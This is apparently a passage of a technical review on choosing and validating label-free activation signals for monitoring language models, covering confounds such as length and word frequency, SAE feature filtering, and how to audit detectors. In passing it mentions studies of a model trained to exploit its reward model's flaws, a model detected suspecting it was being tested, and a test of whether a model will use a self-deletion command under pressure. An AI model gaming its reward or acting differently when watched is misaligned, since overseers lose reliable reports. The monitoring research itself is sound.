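A simple precaution is to standardise each coordinate by subtracting its average and dividing by its standard deviation. Timkey and van Schijndel found that cosine similarity agreed better with human judgements of word similarity after this change. HaloScope subtracts the average but does not rescale, while the Mahalanobis distance does both. Standardising stops one coordinate from dominating, but it amplifies noise in coordinates that barely vary. It also doesn't make truth more prominent when many coordinates respond to wording together.

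### A learned score that favours common words

Word frequency correlates with at least one kind of learned score, the ratings that reward models give. A reward model is a language model retrained to rate replies, usually using data on human preferences. *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens* (2025) compares ten reward models' scores for single words with how common each word is in English. More common words got higher scores in all ten models when the prompt asked for the best thing, in eight when it asked for the greatest, and in seven when it asked for the worst.

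Pleasant words are also more common in English, which could explain much of the effect of word frequency. After the researchers controlled for sentiment, the effect remained in only two models when the prompt used "best" and five when it used "greatest", but in eight when it used "worst". The effect is therefore real but depends on the prompt. Training the reward models with labels did not remove it.

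Checking a signal for the same problem requires an estimate of token frequency. *Representational Curvature Modulates Behavioral Uncertainty in Large Language Models* (2026) obtains one from the model itself by generating 1,000 short sequences and averaging the model's predicted probabilities over every position. The study then controls for these frequencies when testing whether the curvature of successive activations predicts the model's uncertainty about the next token.

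Estimates of word frequency are least reliable for the rare words that matter most. *Revisiting the Estimation of Unigram Surprisal in Computational Psycholinguistics* (2026) points out that even an unbiased estimate of a word's probability overstates, on average, its surprisal, which is minus the logarithm of the probability. Suppose the true probability is 1% and two samples give 0.5% and 1.5%. The average of these estimates is correct, but their surprisals of 7.64 and 6.06 bits average 6.85 bits, above the true 6.64. The bias disappears only if the estimate has no random error.

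### When unfamiliar data look more likely

The oldest way to detect anomalies without labels is to train a model on normal data and flag inputs to which it assigns low probability. This method uses the model's output probabilities instead of its activations, and its failures are well documented.

Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018), in *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?*, trained an image model on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs of animals and vehicles, then tested it on photographs of house numbers. The model gave the house numbers a higher probability than new photographs of animals and vehicles. It needed 2.39 bits per value to encode the house numbers and 3.46 to encode the animals and vehicles, and fewer bits mean higher probability. Each image has 3,072 values, so the difference is about 3,300 bits per image. Two other types of image model had the same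 problem. However, a model trained on house numbers did not give the animals and vehicles a higher probability.

*Entropic Issues in Likelihood-Based OOD Detection* (2021) notes that this happens particularly when the new data are simpler than the training data. In a picture of a house number, for example, neighbouring pixels are easy to predict from one another, even for a model that was not trained on such pictures. Likewise, a model trained on complicated medical notes could score repetitive boilerplate as more normal than real cases.

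The most probable input need not be a typical one. If a coin lands heads 90% of the time, the likeliest single sequence of 100 flips is all heads, but this happens only about once in 38,000 attempts. Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2019) therefore proposed testing whether an input's likelihood is typical of normal data, which flags values that are unusually high as well as unusually low (*Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality*). This worked in several of the difficult image cases, but it can't distinguish normal from abnormal inputs when their likelihoods are similar.

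### Dividing out the background

In *Likelihood Ratios for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Ren, Liu and colleagues (2019) traced such failures to background statistics. They trained a model on DNA from ten known classes of bacteria and tested it on classes discovered later. The model's likelihood separated the two groups with an AUROC of only 0.63, because it depended heavily on the share of the letters G and C, which varies widely between bacteria. For an image model trained on pictures of clothing, the likelihood had a correlation of 0.85 with the number of blank pixels.

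Their remedy assumes that an input *x* has a background part $x_B$ and a meaningful part $x_S$, which are independent. They suggest that in text these could be common function words and content words. The likelihood is then a product:

$$p(x) = p(x_B)\,p(x_S)$$

A second model, $p_0$, learns the background. Ren and colleagues trained it on the same data after randomly changing some of the letters or pixels, typically 10% to 20%, which damages distinctive patterns but preserves much of the overall composition. The logarithm of the ratio between the models is

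$$\log\frac{p(x)}{p_0(x)} = \log\frac{p(x_B)}{p_0(x_B)} + \log\frac{p(x_S)}{p_0(x_S)}$$

If both models predict the background equally well, the first term on the right is zero and only the meaningful part remains. A low ratio then indicates an anomaly.

The ratio raised the AUROC from 0.09 to 0.99 for telling handwritten digits from clothing, and from 0.10 to 0.93 for telling house numbers from CIFAR-10 images. On bacteria, the improvement was smaller, from 0.63 to 0.76. Ren and colleagues chose the amount of noise using examples of other unfamiliar data, so their procedure was not entirely label-free, although they also showed that simulated examples could be used instead.

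An invented example from medicine shows what the ratio can and can't correct. Idarucizumab is an antidote to the blood thinner dabigatran. Aspirin does not reverse heparin, and andexanet does not reverse dabigatran. Suppose a medical model and a background model based only on word frequency assign these surprisals, in bits, to the three words of each answer:

| Answer | Medical model | Background model | Log ratio |
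|---|---|---|---|
| Idarucizumab reverses dabigatran (true) | 8 + 3 + 5 = 16 | 20 + 10 + 18 = 48 | 32 |
| Aspirin reverses heparin (false) | 5 + 3 + 6 = 14 | 13 + 10 + 15 = 38 | 24 |
| Andexanet reverses dabigatran (false) | 9 + 3 + 6 = 18 | 21 + 10 + 18 = 49 | 31 |

An alarm for any answer above 15 bits under the medical model would flag the correct answer, because of its rare drug names, and miss the answer about aspirin. An alarm for ratios below 28 would get both right, but it would miss the false claim about andexanet, which has almost the same ratio as the true answer. The ratio removes the effect of rare words and measures how much better the medical model predicts a text than word frequency does, so a fluent false claim about the right subject can still score well.

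*Shades of Zero* (2025) controls for the same confound statistically instead of using a second model. It compares language models' surprisal at improbable, impossible and inconceivable events, and tests whether the differences persist after accounting for how often each phrase occurs in a corpus of 2.6 trillion tokens.

### How the ratio performs in language models

Zhang, Xiao and colleagues (2024), in *Your Finetuned Large Language Model is Already a Powerful Out-of-distribution Detector*, used a general language model as the background and the same model fine-tuned on normal texts as the specialist. They divided the general model's likelihood by the specialist's, so a high ratio indicates an unfamiliar text. The table shows AUROCs for Llama 2 7B fine-tuned only on normal texts.

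| Normal texts | Unfamiliar texts | Likelihood alone | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Newsgroup posts | Short film-review excerpts (SST-2) | 0.008 | 1.000 |
| Newsgroup posts | Long film reviews (IMDB) | 0.755 | 1.000 |
| Requests in CLINC150 | Other kinds of request | 0.821 | 0.917 |
| Enron emails | Spam | 0.721 | 0.991 |
| SpamAssassin emails | Spam | 0.964 | 0.960 |
| Text messages | Spam | 0.960 | 0.866 |

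The AUROC of 0.008 means likelihood ranked almost every pair in the wrong order. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to length, since the newsgroup posts were much longer than the excerpts and longer texts get lower probabilities. The ratio corrected the ranking completely.

The likelihood ratio did worse than likelihood alone on text messages, where spammers often misspell words on purpose to avoid filters. Odd wording is useful evidence of spam in this case, but the general model and the specialist both give misspellings a low probability, so dividing one probability by the other cancels much of that evidence.

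Short questions caused more serious failures. Zhang and colleagues tested whether the ratio could detect general questions put to MetaMath, a model fine-tuned for mathematics. With the question alone, the AUROC was 0.21 for one set of general questions and 0.13 for another. Letting the model answer first and using the probability of the answer given the question worked better, with AUROCs of 0.74 and 0.75. But for a model fine-tuned on legal texts, this version had an AUROC of 0.13 on the second set and 0.005 on a third, where the probability of the answer alone reached 0.99. Someone without labels could not have known which version to use.

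These results show that frequency, length and wording can cause a working detector to make errors, and that a correction can make the detector worse. But they concern texts from an unfamiliar source, and none of the tests measured whether an answer was true.

### Ranking sparse features without labels

The same problem arises in choosing among the features of a sparse autoencoder. There can be tens of thousands of them, so an operator needs a way to make a shortlist. Without labels, the obvious criteria are how often a feature is active, how strongly, and how much its activity changes between two collections of text. If $a_{ij}$ is the activity of feature *j* in text *i*, its rate over *N* texts is

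$$\rho_j = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}[a_{ij} > 0]$$

where the bracket counts as 1 if the feature is active and 0 otherwise. Its average strength is the mean of $a_{ij}$.

Suppose an operator compares last month's conversations with this month's, in search of a new kind of misbehaviour:

| Feature responds to | Rate last month | Rate this month | Difference (points) | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
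| Punctuation | 100% | 100% | 0 | 1 |
| Bullet points | 10% | 60% | 50 | 6 |
| The name of a new product | 0.01% | 5% | 4.99 | 500 |
| Deception | 0.1% | 1% | 0.9 | 10 |

Ranking the features by rate puts punctuation first, by difference puts bullet points first, and by ratio puts the product name first. The deception feature has become ten times as common but comes first in none of the three rankings.

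Length also affects the rate, as it affects a maximum over tokens. When answers get longer, many features seem to become more common even if the model processes each token the same way.

### Filtering features with random tokens

Wong, Sajjad and Siddique (2026), in *LangFIR*, looked for features that represent a particular language, such as German. Many of the features that were consistently active on German text turned out to respond to punctuation, whitespace or other patterns found in every language. The researchers filtered them out using nonsense:

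1. Collect sentences in the target language. About 100 are enough for a stable result.
2. For each sentence, draw random tokens from the model's vocabulary to make a sequence of similar length.
3. Average each feature's activity over the tokens of each sequence.
4. List the features that are active in every sentence, and those that are active in every random sequence.
5. Remove the second list from the first.

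In Llama 3.1 8B, the lists overlapped almost completely, and typically fewer than five features per language remained. For languages other than English, the top remaining feature was strongly active in its own language and almost inactive in the other four tested. Removing a language's top two features from the activations made the model worse at predicting text in that language but hardly affected its predictions in the other languages. English was an exception, perhaps because the model's English features are entangled with general concepts.

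To test the filter, Wong and colleagues used the features to make the model write in a chosen language. Without the filter, the share of outputs in the right language was about 18 times lower, even after they retuned the other settings. This is direct evidence that features chosen by activation rate can be mostly irrelevant to the target, although the task was controlling the model rather than monitoring it.

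The method would be harder to adapt to a target such as deception. The operator would need to collect deceptive texts, which is a form of labelling, whereas German sentences are easy to find. Random tokens also lack grammar, a topic and the structure of a conversation, so a feature that responds to any fluent dialogue could pass the filter. Ordinary honest dialogue would be a better comparison. Wong and colleagues suggest extending the method to other concepts but have not tested this.

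### Features that are almost always on

One shortcut is to discard every feature that is active very often. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024) gives some support for this. When autoencoders trained on GPT-2 Small could have 512 features active at once, they learned many dense features, which are active on a large share of tokens. These features resembled principal components more than specific concepts and seemed noticeably harder to interpret.

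Sun, Stolfo and colleagues (2025), in *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*, found that dense features reflect something in the activations themselves and are not just a by-product of training. Working with Gemma 2 2B, they counted a feature as dense if it was active on more than 10% of tokens. When they removed the directions of these features from the activations and trained a new autoencoder, it learned almost no dense features. Removing the directions of an equal number of other features did not have this effect.

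Some dense features represent properties that could easily confound a monitor. One group tracks how far a token is from the start of the text, so at the last token it measures total length. Others, in early layers, separate nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs from function words. In the last layer, about a fifth of the dense features promote or suppress next tokens that begin with a particular letter. One pair of features, whose meaning is generally unclear, reproduces most of the first principal component, so an operator who selects the direction of greatest variance could get a signal they can't interpret.

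Other dense features could help an operator tell when the model is unsure, and discarding all dense features could lose that signal. In the last layer, 40% of dense features lie largely in directions that have little direct effect on the next token. Removing some of these changed the model's uncertainty much more than removing random features, and the combined activity of one pair correlated strongly with that uncertainty. Sun and colleagues could explain fewer than half of the dense features they found, so frequent activity is a reason to examine a feature more closely but not enough to reject it.

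Even a careful description of a feature may apply only to the text it came from. In the middle layers, Sun and colleagues found pairs of dense features that seem to track whichever topic is current. In one document, a pair distinguished facts about a casino from the search for a buyer, and in another, healthcare from a press conference. When they steered the model's writing with such pairs, a model judge given examples from the same document could usually match the output to one of the two features, and labeled only 2% to 5% of cases unclear. When the examples came from other documents, it labeled 53% to 80% unclear. An operator who chose one of these features by its description in a few documents could end up monitoring a different topic in the next.

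## Testing a signal before relying on it

A signal chosen without labels may track the target, or it may track length, wording, a name or a topic. The selection procedure can't distinguish these cases, but testing can to some extent. Several tests need no labels for the target, because a program can measure length or wording in any text. The table lists the tests in roughly the order in which to run them, because rejecting a signal early avoids the work of labelling data to test it.

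| Check | Labels for the target | What a bad result shows | What a good result leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Surface baseline | Optional | Visible text would do the job | Properties that the baseline doesn't measure |
| Correlation with a confound | Optional | The signal largely follows the confound | Whether the rest follows the target |
| Matched subsets | Needed | The signal worked only through the confound | Differences that remain within a group |
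| Planted distractors | Not needed | The signal responds to something irrelevant | Distractors that nobody thought to plant |
| Held-out names and templates | Needed | The signal depends on particular wording | Confounds that all the templates share |
| Random probes, shuffled labels | Needed | The score owes little to the chosen direction | Every confound |
| Written readout of activations | Not needed | High scores go with an unexpected theme | Weak properties that the readout omits |
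| Labelled audit | About 100 | The signal detects poorly | Cases unlike the audited ones |

### Surface baselines

A surface baseline is a detector that uses only visible text, such as its length or its words. If it predicts the target as well as the signal does, an operator has little reason to read activations. An operator with no labels can train the baseline to predict the signal instead of the target. If length and word counts explain 95% of the signal's variance on new texts, the activations add almost nothing. If they explain 20%, the remaining 80% could reflect the target, another confound or noise.

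Ivanova, Tyagi and colleagues included such a baseline in nine tasks about models' written reasoning. Their baseline was a simple classifier trained on TF-IDF scores, which count the words in a text and give more weight to rare ones. One task is to read part of Qwen3-32B's reasoning and predict whether the model will stop within the next 100 tokens. In another, a user keeps telling Gemma 3 27B that its answers are wrong, and the detector predicts whether the model will use a command that supposedly deletes it.

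One study compared word counts from a model's reasoning with three kinds of probe and with GPT-5.2 reading the same reasoning. It tested each method on familiar data and on shifted data. For the stopping task, the shift meant training on non-mathematical problems and testing on mathematics puzzles. Across the seven yes-no tasks, the probes and the word counts all beat GPT-5.2 on average when the data shifted, though seven tasks are too few for a firm ranking.

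The word counts used only the text, and they were among the methods that scored clearly above chance. Without them, the comparison between probes and GPT-5.2 would have looked like evidence that activations hold information the text lacks. GPT-5.2 did poorly partly because its decision threshold was badly placed. On the stopping task with shifted data, its confidence scores led to a prediction of "stop" in 93% of cases, although "stop" was correct in only half.

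### A large comparison of hallucination detectors

In *PARALLAX*, Hussain and Kantarcioglu (2026) tested 22 detection methods on six sets of questions and answers. They ran all 22 on Llama 3.3 70B and a handful on 11 other models as well. Four of the six sets supply ready-made true and false answers. On one of these, HaluEval, a word-overlap baseline reached an AUROC of 0.98 without using any activations. Two methods that read activations did only slightly better, scoring 1.00.

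The baseline compares the false answer with the reference answer:

$$s = \cos\big(\text{tfidf}(r_{\text{false}}),\ \text{tfidf}(r_{\text{reference}})\big)$$

As printed, this gives one score per question, so it can't separate the true answer from the false one. Hussain and Kantarcioglu presumably compared each answer with the reference in turn. An operator doesn't have the reference answer, so a classifier trained on word counts is a more practical check.

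Their most informative experiment kept the questions and changed the answers. DRIFT, their probe trained on labels, scored 0.96 on HaluEval's ready-made answers but 0.62 on answers that Llama wrote freely. They attribute most of the drop to how the benchmark was built. Some of it may occur because a model's own mistakes are harder to spot than HaluEval's false answers, which ChatGPT wrote.

The other two sets, RAGTruth and HaluBench, use freely generated answers. These are some of the AUROCs for Llama 3.3 70B:

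| Method | Trained on labels | RAGTruth | HaluBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAPLMA (probe at one layer) | Yes | 0.46 | 0.91 |
| DRIFT (probe on differences between layers) | Yes | 0.47 | 0.91 |
| Activation variance across ten answers | Yes | 0.78 | 0.82 |
| Contrast with deliberately corrupted answers | No | 0.57 | 0.68 |
| HaloScope | No | 0.51 | 0.67 |
| MIND (pseudo-labels from entropy) | No | 0.51 | 0.67 |
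| EigenScore | No | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| HalluShift (distance between two layers) | No | 0.52 | 0.31 |
| Word overlap | – | – | 0.77 |

Hussain and Kantarcioglu conclude that label-free detectors perform near chance on freely generated answers, but their text doesn't match their tables in several places. They write that every method scores between 0.43 and 0.57 on RAGTruth, but the table lists activation variance at 0.78. They describe HaloScope and MIND as near chance on HaluBench, at 0.62 or below, but the table lists both at 0.67. Even with only 100 test answers, 0.67 would be about three standard errors above chance. Two other methods also score exactly 0.67 on HaluBench, which is odd enough to justify checking the code.

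The word-overlap baseline's score on HaluBench matters most, but it is given as 0.77 in the table and about 0.50 in a figure that presents the dataset as free of the artefact. DRIFT scores 0.915 and its reported lead over the baseline is 0.144, which puts the baseline at 0.771, so the lead was calculated from the higher value. If 0.77 is right, HaluBench also rewards word overlap, and every label-free detector in the table does worse than the baseline.

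Other figures vary between tables too. The method based on corrupted answers scores 0.54 on HaluEval in the main results and 0.97 in the table meant to verify them. I would not rely on any single figure in these tables. The findings from the experiment with freely written HaluEval answers and the wide gap between trained and label-free methods on HaluBench probably hold despite these problems.

### Two versions of HaloScope

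A method's name can also cover different calculations. Hussain and Kantarcioglu describe HaloScope as scoring the reconstruction error left by a small number of principal directions. In the original, Du and colleagues score how far an answer lies from the average along those directions. For a centred activation *f* and *k* directions $v_j$, the two quantities are complementary parts of the same squared length:

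$$\|f\|^2 = \underbrace{\sum_{j=1}^{k}(f\cdot v_j)^2}_{\text{along the directions}} + \underbrace{\Big\|f-\sum_{j=1}^{k}(f\cdot v_j)\,v_j\Big\|^2}_{\text{reconstruction error}}$$

For example, one answer might lie 3 units from the average along the main direction and 1 unit from it in the other directions, while a second answer has these distances swapped. The squared distance along the main direction is then 9 for the first answer and 1 for the second, and the squared distance in the other directions is 1 and 9, so the two versions rank the answers in opposite orders. The original version also trains a classifier on pseudo-labels derived from its scores.

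This version's score of 0.51 on TruthfulQA is therefore weak evidence about the 0.79 that Du and colleagues obtained. They also used a different model and tested on answers that the model wrote itself. However, Hussain and Kantarcioglu mention a later run with corrected official code, so the method they ran may differ from the one they describe.

### Correlation with each suspected confound

Checking whether a signal correlates with output length, word frequency or the amount of punctuation doesn't require knowing which answers are wrong. A high correlation suggests that the signal may be a spurious proxy but doesn't prove it, because the rest of the signal's variation may still track the target.

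With some labels, a partial correlation estimates what remains. Suppose the signal *S* has a correlation of 0.8 with length *L*, length has a correlation of 0.3 with errors *E*, and the signal also has a correlation of 0.3 with errors. If the signal were only a noisy copy of length, its correlation with errors would be 0.8 × 0.3 = 0.24. The partial correlation subtracts this amount and rescales the rest:

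$$r_{SE\cdot L} = \frac{r_{SE}-r_{SL}\,r_{LE}}{\sqrt{(1-r_{SL}^2)(1-r_{LE}^2)}} = \frac{0.3-0.24}{\sqrt{0.36\times 0.91}} \approx 0.10$$

About two thirds of the apparent relationship disappears, leaving a correlation of about 0.10. With 100 labelled answers, the standard error is also about 0.10, so the true correlation could easily be zero. It would take about 400 answers for a correlation of 0.10 to be two standard errors above zero.

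The formula removes only a straight-line relationship. Using ranks instead of raw values handles any relationship that steadily rises or falls, but a signal that is high for both very short and very long answers would still pass.

Controlling for length can also weaken a real relationship between a signal and errors if errors make responses longer. Suppose a model that has made a mistake tends to keep checking its work, so errors and length have a correlation of 0.8. The signal responds directly to errors, with a correlation of 0.6, and is related to length only through them. Its correlation with length is then 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.48, and its partial correlation with errors is 0.41. Controlling for length has cut the correlation by about a third, although length had no effect on the signal.

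Correlations alone can't distinguish these two situations, but an experiment can help. The operator can ask for shorter answers to the same questions and check whether the signal still separates wrong answers from right ones.

### Controlling for the model's own confidence

Confidence is a different kind of confound because it often does predict errors. A signal that merely repeats confidence isn't worth the effort of a probe, since an operator can read the model's output probabilities without one.

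Carmichael (2026), in *Architecture Determines Observability of Transformers*, measured how much of a probe's performance survives this control. The target was the model's loss on each token of Wikipedia text, which is high when the model gave the actual next token a low probability. The text itself supplies the labels. For GPT-2 with 124 million parameters, the rank correlation between a linear probe and the loss changed as follows:

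| Controls | Correlation with loss |
|---|---|
| None | 0.514 |
| Highest output probability | 0.289 |
| The same, plus the activation's length as a vector | 0.289 |
| The same two, plus the entropy of the output probabilities | 0.211 |

Across 14 models, controlling for the highest probability and the activation's length removed an average of 60.3% of the correlation (range 43.8% to 75.8%). On GPT-2, a correlation of 0.319 remained even when a small neural network was used to control for the same two quantities more flexibly, so the remainder isn't just poorly calibrated confidence.

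The label-free signals did worse. Carmichael tested four statistics that need no training, including the activation's length and the share of its components that are active. After the control, their correlations with the loss ranged from −0.110 to −0.002, compared with 0.282 for the trained probe at the same layer. These statistics are cruder than CCS or HaloScope, and loss on the next token is not the same as a false answer, so the result doesn't directly apply to detecting false answers with those methods. But it shows that a plausible statistic may add little to the output probabilities.

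The control has to be run on the model in use, because results can differ even within a model family. A clear signal remained in the Llama model with 1 billion parameters but not in those with 3 billion or 8 billion. Agreement between repeated runs is weak reassurance, because every run can be undertrained in the same way. On Qwen2.5 0.5B, probes trained from different random starting points on fewer than about 400,000 tokens all gave similar correlations near the floor because they were undertrained. With more than about 540,000 tokens, the correlation rose to a healthy level.

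### Matched subsets

An operator can compare only cases that have about the same amount of a confound, instead of adjusting for it with a formula. In the answer-length example from the beginning, 10 of 100 short answers and 40 of 100 long ones were wrong, which gave the signal an AUROC of 0.70. Comparing each wrong answer only with right answers in its own length group lowers the AUROC to 0.50.

Matching reduces the usable data. In that example, only 3,300 of the 7,500 pairs have the wrong and right answers in the same group. Texts in the same group can also still differ in length. Ivanova and colleagues balanced the stopping task within buckets of 500 tokens, because reasoning that is about to end tends to be longer, but a text of 50 tokens and one of 450 still share a bucket, so some effect of length can remain. The researchers also balanced the two outcomes for each prompt, since a detector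 could otherwise succeed by identifying problems on which the reasoning tends to end soon.

After this balancing, every probe still had an AUROC above 0.90 on the shifted data, so simple differences in length don't explain their success. However, the way the labels were made makes the test easier than real use. Ivanova and colleagues resampled the model's continuation 50 times from each point and kept only the points where at least 45 continuations agreed. This makes the labels reliable but excludes the undecided cases, which an operator's traffic includes.

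Matching also can't correct for one method having access to more information than another. If a task hides the beginning of the reasoning, later activations still carry information about the hidden part, which a probe can use but a model that reads only the visible text can't.

### Planted distractors

In a planted-distractor test, the operator adds an irrelevant property to texts at random and measures how the signal changes. The property could be a closing remark, bullet points, or the words "Banana" and "Shed" from the earlier experiments. The test needs no labels because it compares each text with and without the property.

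The shift is most informative when compared with the gap between right and wrong answers that the monitor relies on. For bell-shaped scores, an AUROC of 0.70 means that wrong answers score about 0.74 standard deviations higher than right ones on average. If adding bullet points also raises the score by 0.74 standard deviations, a right answer with bullet points gets the same average score as a wrong one without them.

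An operator who plants a distractor after choosing a signal tests only that signal. To test whether the selection procedure would pick the distractor, the operator has to add it to the data before running the procedure, which is closer to what Farquhar and colleagues did. A procedure can fail this second test even when the signal it found on clean data passes the first.

A response to the distractor doesn't always count against the signal. If the added remark contains a false claim, a good truth detector ought to react, so the operator should check that the remark doesn't change the target.

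### Held-out names and templates

When thousands of prompts come from a few templates, a random split puts the same wording in the training and test data. The operator should instead hold out whole templates and whole sets of names, as Johnston and colleagues did to remove the shortcut of recognising the name Bob. As evidence of how the signal will do on a new template, a thousand prompts built from ten templates are closer to ten examples than to a thousand.

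A harsher version of the test uses an entirely different set of questions. Hussain and Kantarcioglu trained DRIFT on each of their six sets and tested it on all of them. On HaluBench, it scored 0.725 when trained on HaluEval, 0.307 when trained on RAGTruth, and 0.327 when trained on medical questions. The last two versions ranked the answers mostly the wrong way round, and an operator without labels for the new questions could not tell.

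A signal that transfers poorly may still be valid where it worked, for example because it detects only one kind of error. Good transfer shows that the signal doesn't depend on a single template, but it may still track a confound, such as length, that behaves the same way in every template tested.

### Random probes and shuffled labels

A chosen signal can be compared with random probes, which have the same form but point in arbitrary directions. If one in ten random probes does as well, the selection achieved little. This comparison is especially useful when the sign is chosen using labels, as in Roger's experiments.

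Shuffling assigns the true labels to the wrong cases and measures the score again. How informative this is depends on which steps the operator repeats. Hussain and Kantarcioglu shuffled the test labels 30 times without changing the probe, and the average scores were between 0.495 and 0.502. But an average over random labellings is always close to 0.5, whatever the probe. One method that scored 1.00 on the medical questions had a shuffled average of 0.497, even though Hussain and Kantarcioglu attribute the 1.00 to how the benchmark was constructed.

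The spread of the shuffled scores is more informative than their average because it shows how high a score can get by chance. Thirty shuffles give only a rough picture of that spread. A real score will beat all 30 by chance about once in 31 tests, so across 130 combinations of method and dataset, we would expect about four false successes.

A better version shuffles the labels and then repeats every step that uses them, including the choice of layer, prompt and sign. If the best of 32 layers reaches 0.60 on shuffled labels, a score of 0.62 on the real ones is weak evidence of a real signal. Carmichael reports that both random probes and shuffled labels gave correlations near zero, which makes it unlikely that the result is an accident of the fitting. But neither check can expose a spurious proxy. Shuffling also breaks the link between the confound and the label, so a probe that only detects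 length would still pass.

### Asking what a signal encodes

Correlations, matching and planted distractors all start from a confound that someone has suspected. Natural language autoencoders, which Fraser-Taliente and colleagues introduced in May 2026, could help find the others. They consist of two language models:

1. A verbaliser takes a single activation and writes a short description of it.
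2. A reconstructor reads only the description and tries to reproduce the activation.
3. Training rewards the verbaliser for descriptions that allow an accurate reconstruction, and improves the reconstructor at the same time.

The measure of success is the fraction of variance explained, where *h* is the activation, $\hat{h}$ its reconstruction and $\bar{h}$ the average activation:

$$\text{FVE} = 1-\frac{\mathbb{E}\,\|h-\hat{h}\|^2}{\mathbb{E}\,\|h-\bar{h}\|^2}$$

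Both models are first trained on text summaries written by Claude, which brings this figure to about 0.3 or 0.4. Further training raises it to between 0.6 and 0.8. Nobody has to label what the activations mean.

To examine a signal, an operator could collect the tokens where it is highest and lowest, generate descriptions for both groups, mix them, and have a reader look for themes that distinguish the groups. If descriptions of the high group often mention numbered lists, the operator can test lists as a possible confound. The method has already revealed unexpected causes. When an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian, the descriptions mentioned a Russian-speaking user well before the reply began. This led the researchers to training examples in which someone had translated the prompt into English but not the response.

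The descriptions contain many false statements, and the rate stayed about the same throughout training. For a text about Korean historical records, one description named a chronicle that the text never mentioned. Claims were more often true when they concerned the general theme rather than details, and when they recurred over neighbouring tokens. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues could check only claims about the input text, so nobody knows the error rate for claims about what a model believes or intends.

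A description also covers the whole activation rather than the specific signal under test. The 20% to 40% of the variance left unexplained could easily contain a weak property such as deception, and training does little to make the verbaliser mention it. Whether a description mentions a property can also depend on the layer. In a model trained to exploit known flaws in its reward model, descriptions from just before the middle layer referred to those flaws as a known phenomenon, while descriptions from two thirds of the way through did not.

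The method can also pick up a conversation's topic rather than the model's state of mind. When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used it to detect whether Claude suspected it was being tested, it flagged 2 of 50 ordinary coding transcripts, and both were conversations about designing tests. Asking a direct question doesn't fix this. In versions trained to answer questions about an activation, scores moved by about 10% either way when the wording changed, and the question itself gave the model material for a made-up answer.

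Each description takes about 500 tokens, so the method suits a sample of high and low scores better than monitoring every token. In December 2026, Lindsey called it increasingly urgent to improve, evaluate and deploy methods that inspect activations. For now, a description can suggest what to test next, but it isn't enough to show that a signal is reliable.

### What a small labelled audit buys

Eventually someone has to look at real cases and mark which ones have the target. For an AUROC of *A*, measured on $n_1$ errors and $n_0$ correct cases, a standard approximation for the standard error is

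$$\text{SE}^2 = \frac{A(1-A)+(n_1-1)\left(\frac{A}{2-A}-A^2\right)+(n_0-1)\left(\frac{2A^2}{1+A}-A^2\right)}{n_1 n_0}$$

With 50 errors, 50 correct cases and an AUROC of 0.70, the standard error is 0.052, so the 95% interval runs from about 0.60 to 0.80. The interval excludes 0.5, so this sample is enough to show that the signal is better than chance and whether high values go with errors or with correct cases, but not to choose between signals with AUROCs of 0.70 and 0.75. Halving the standard error takes four times as many cases of each kind.

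The size of the rarer group limits an audit's precision. An audit of 100 cases with only 10 errors has a standard error of 0.096, nearly twice as large. If 5% of answers are wrong, a random sample needs about 1,000 answers to yield 50 errors. Auditing only the highest-scoring cases takes less work but can't reveal errors that the signal misses. To find those errors, auditors can sample from every part of the score range and then weight each part by its share of ordinary traffic.

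The formula can also be used to check published results. Hussain and Kantarcioglu say they held out a fifth of each dataset for testing, which leaves 100 answers for HaluBench. The 95% interval for DRIFT's AUROC of 0.915 should then extend about 0.06 either way. They report an interval of 0.889 to 0.938, which is less than half as wide and matches what all 500 answers would give. They may have pooled predictions from several splits, but the width doesn't fit the procedure they describe.

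An audit with only 50 correct cases provides little evidence about the alarm threshold. Gao calculated that confirming a 5% false-alarm rate requires at least 59. Any bias in the audit's labels, such as a preference for short answers, will also bias its results.

### Why not train on those labels?

Someone with 100 labelled cases could use them to train a probe instead of testing a signal chosen without labels, and sometimes this is the better choice. On HaluBench, the probes trained on labels scored 0.91 and the best label-free method scored 0.68, but those probes had several hundred labels rather than 100.

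How well a probe trained on only 100 labels performs depends on how many directions contain noise. Suppose the average activations of right and wrong answers are 2 units apart, and the activations vary with a standard deviation of 1 in every direction. The ideal probe has an AUROC of 0.92. A probe built from the difference between the average activations of 50 right and 50 wrong answers also picks up sampling noise from every direction. Its AUROC on new cases is about 0.84 with 100 directions but about 0.59 with 4,096, where a label-free signal with an AUROC of 0.70 would beat it.

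Real activations vary much more in some directions than in others, so they usually fall between these cases. A reasonable compromise is to use unlabelled data to narrow the choice to a few candidate signals, then use the labels to choose among them or combine them. Picking the better of two signs uses very little of the evidence in 100 labels, but fitting 4,096 weights can use all of it.

An operator cannot fairly test a probe on the same labels used to train it. Holding out half the labels for testing leaves 25 errors and 25 correct cases, which raises the standard error at an AUROC of 0.70 to 0.074. Cross-validation, which places each case in the test group in turn, recovers much of the lost precision. The operator can therefore train a probe with cross-validation and compare it with the label-free signal on the same cases, and should use the probe if it performs clearly better.

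The remaining reason not to train a probe on the labelled cases is that they include only cases people can judge. The probe may learn features peculiar to easy questions or known failures. A signal chosen from unlabelled data can draw on the hard cases as well, but the audit can't confirm that it works on them because it contains none. For a failure that has never occurred, the audit has no examples to test, so the operator can measure only false alarms.
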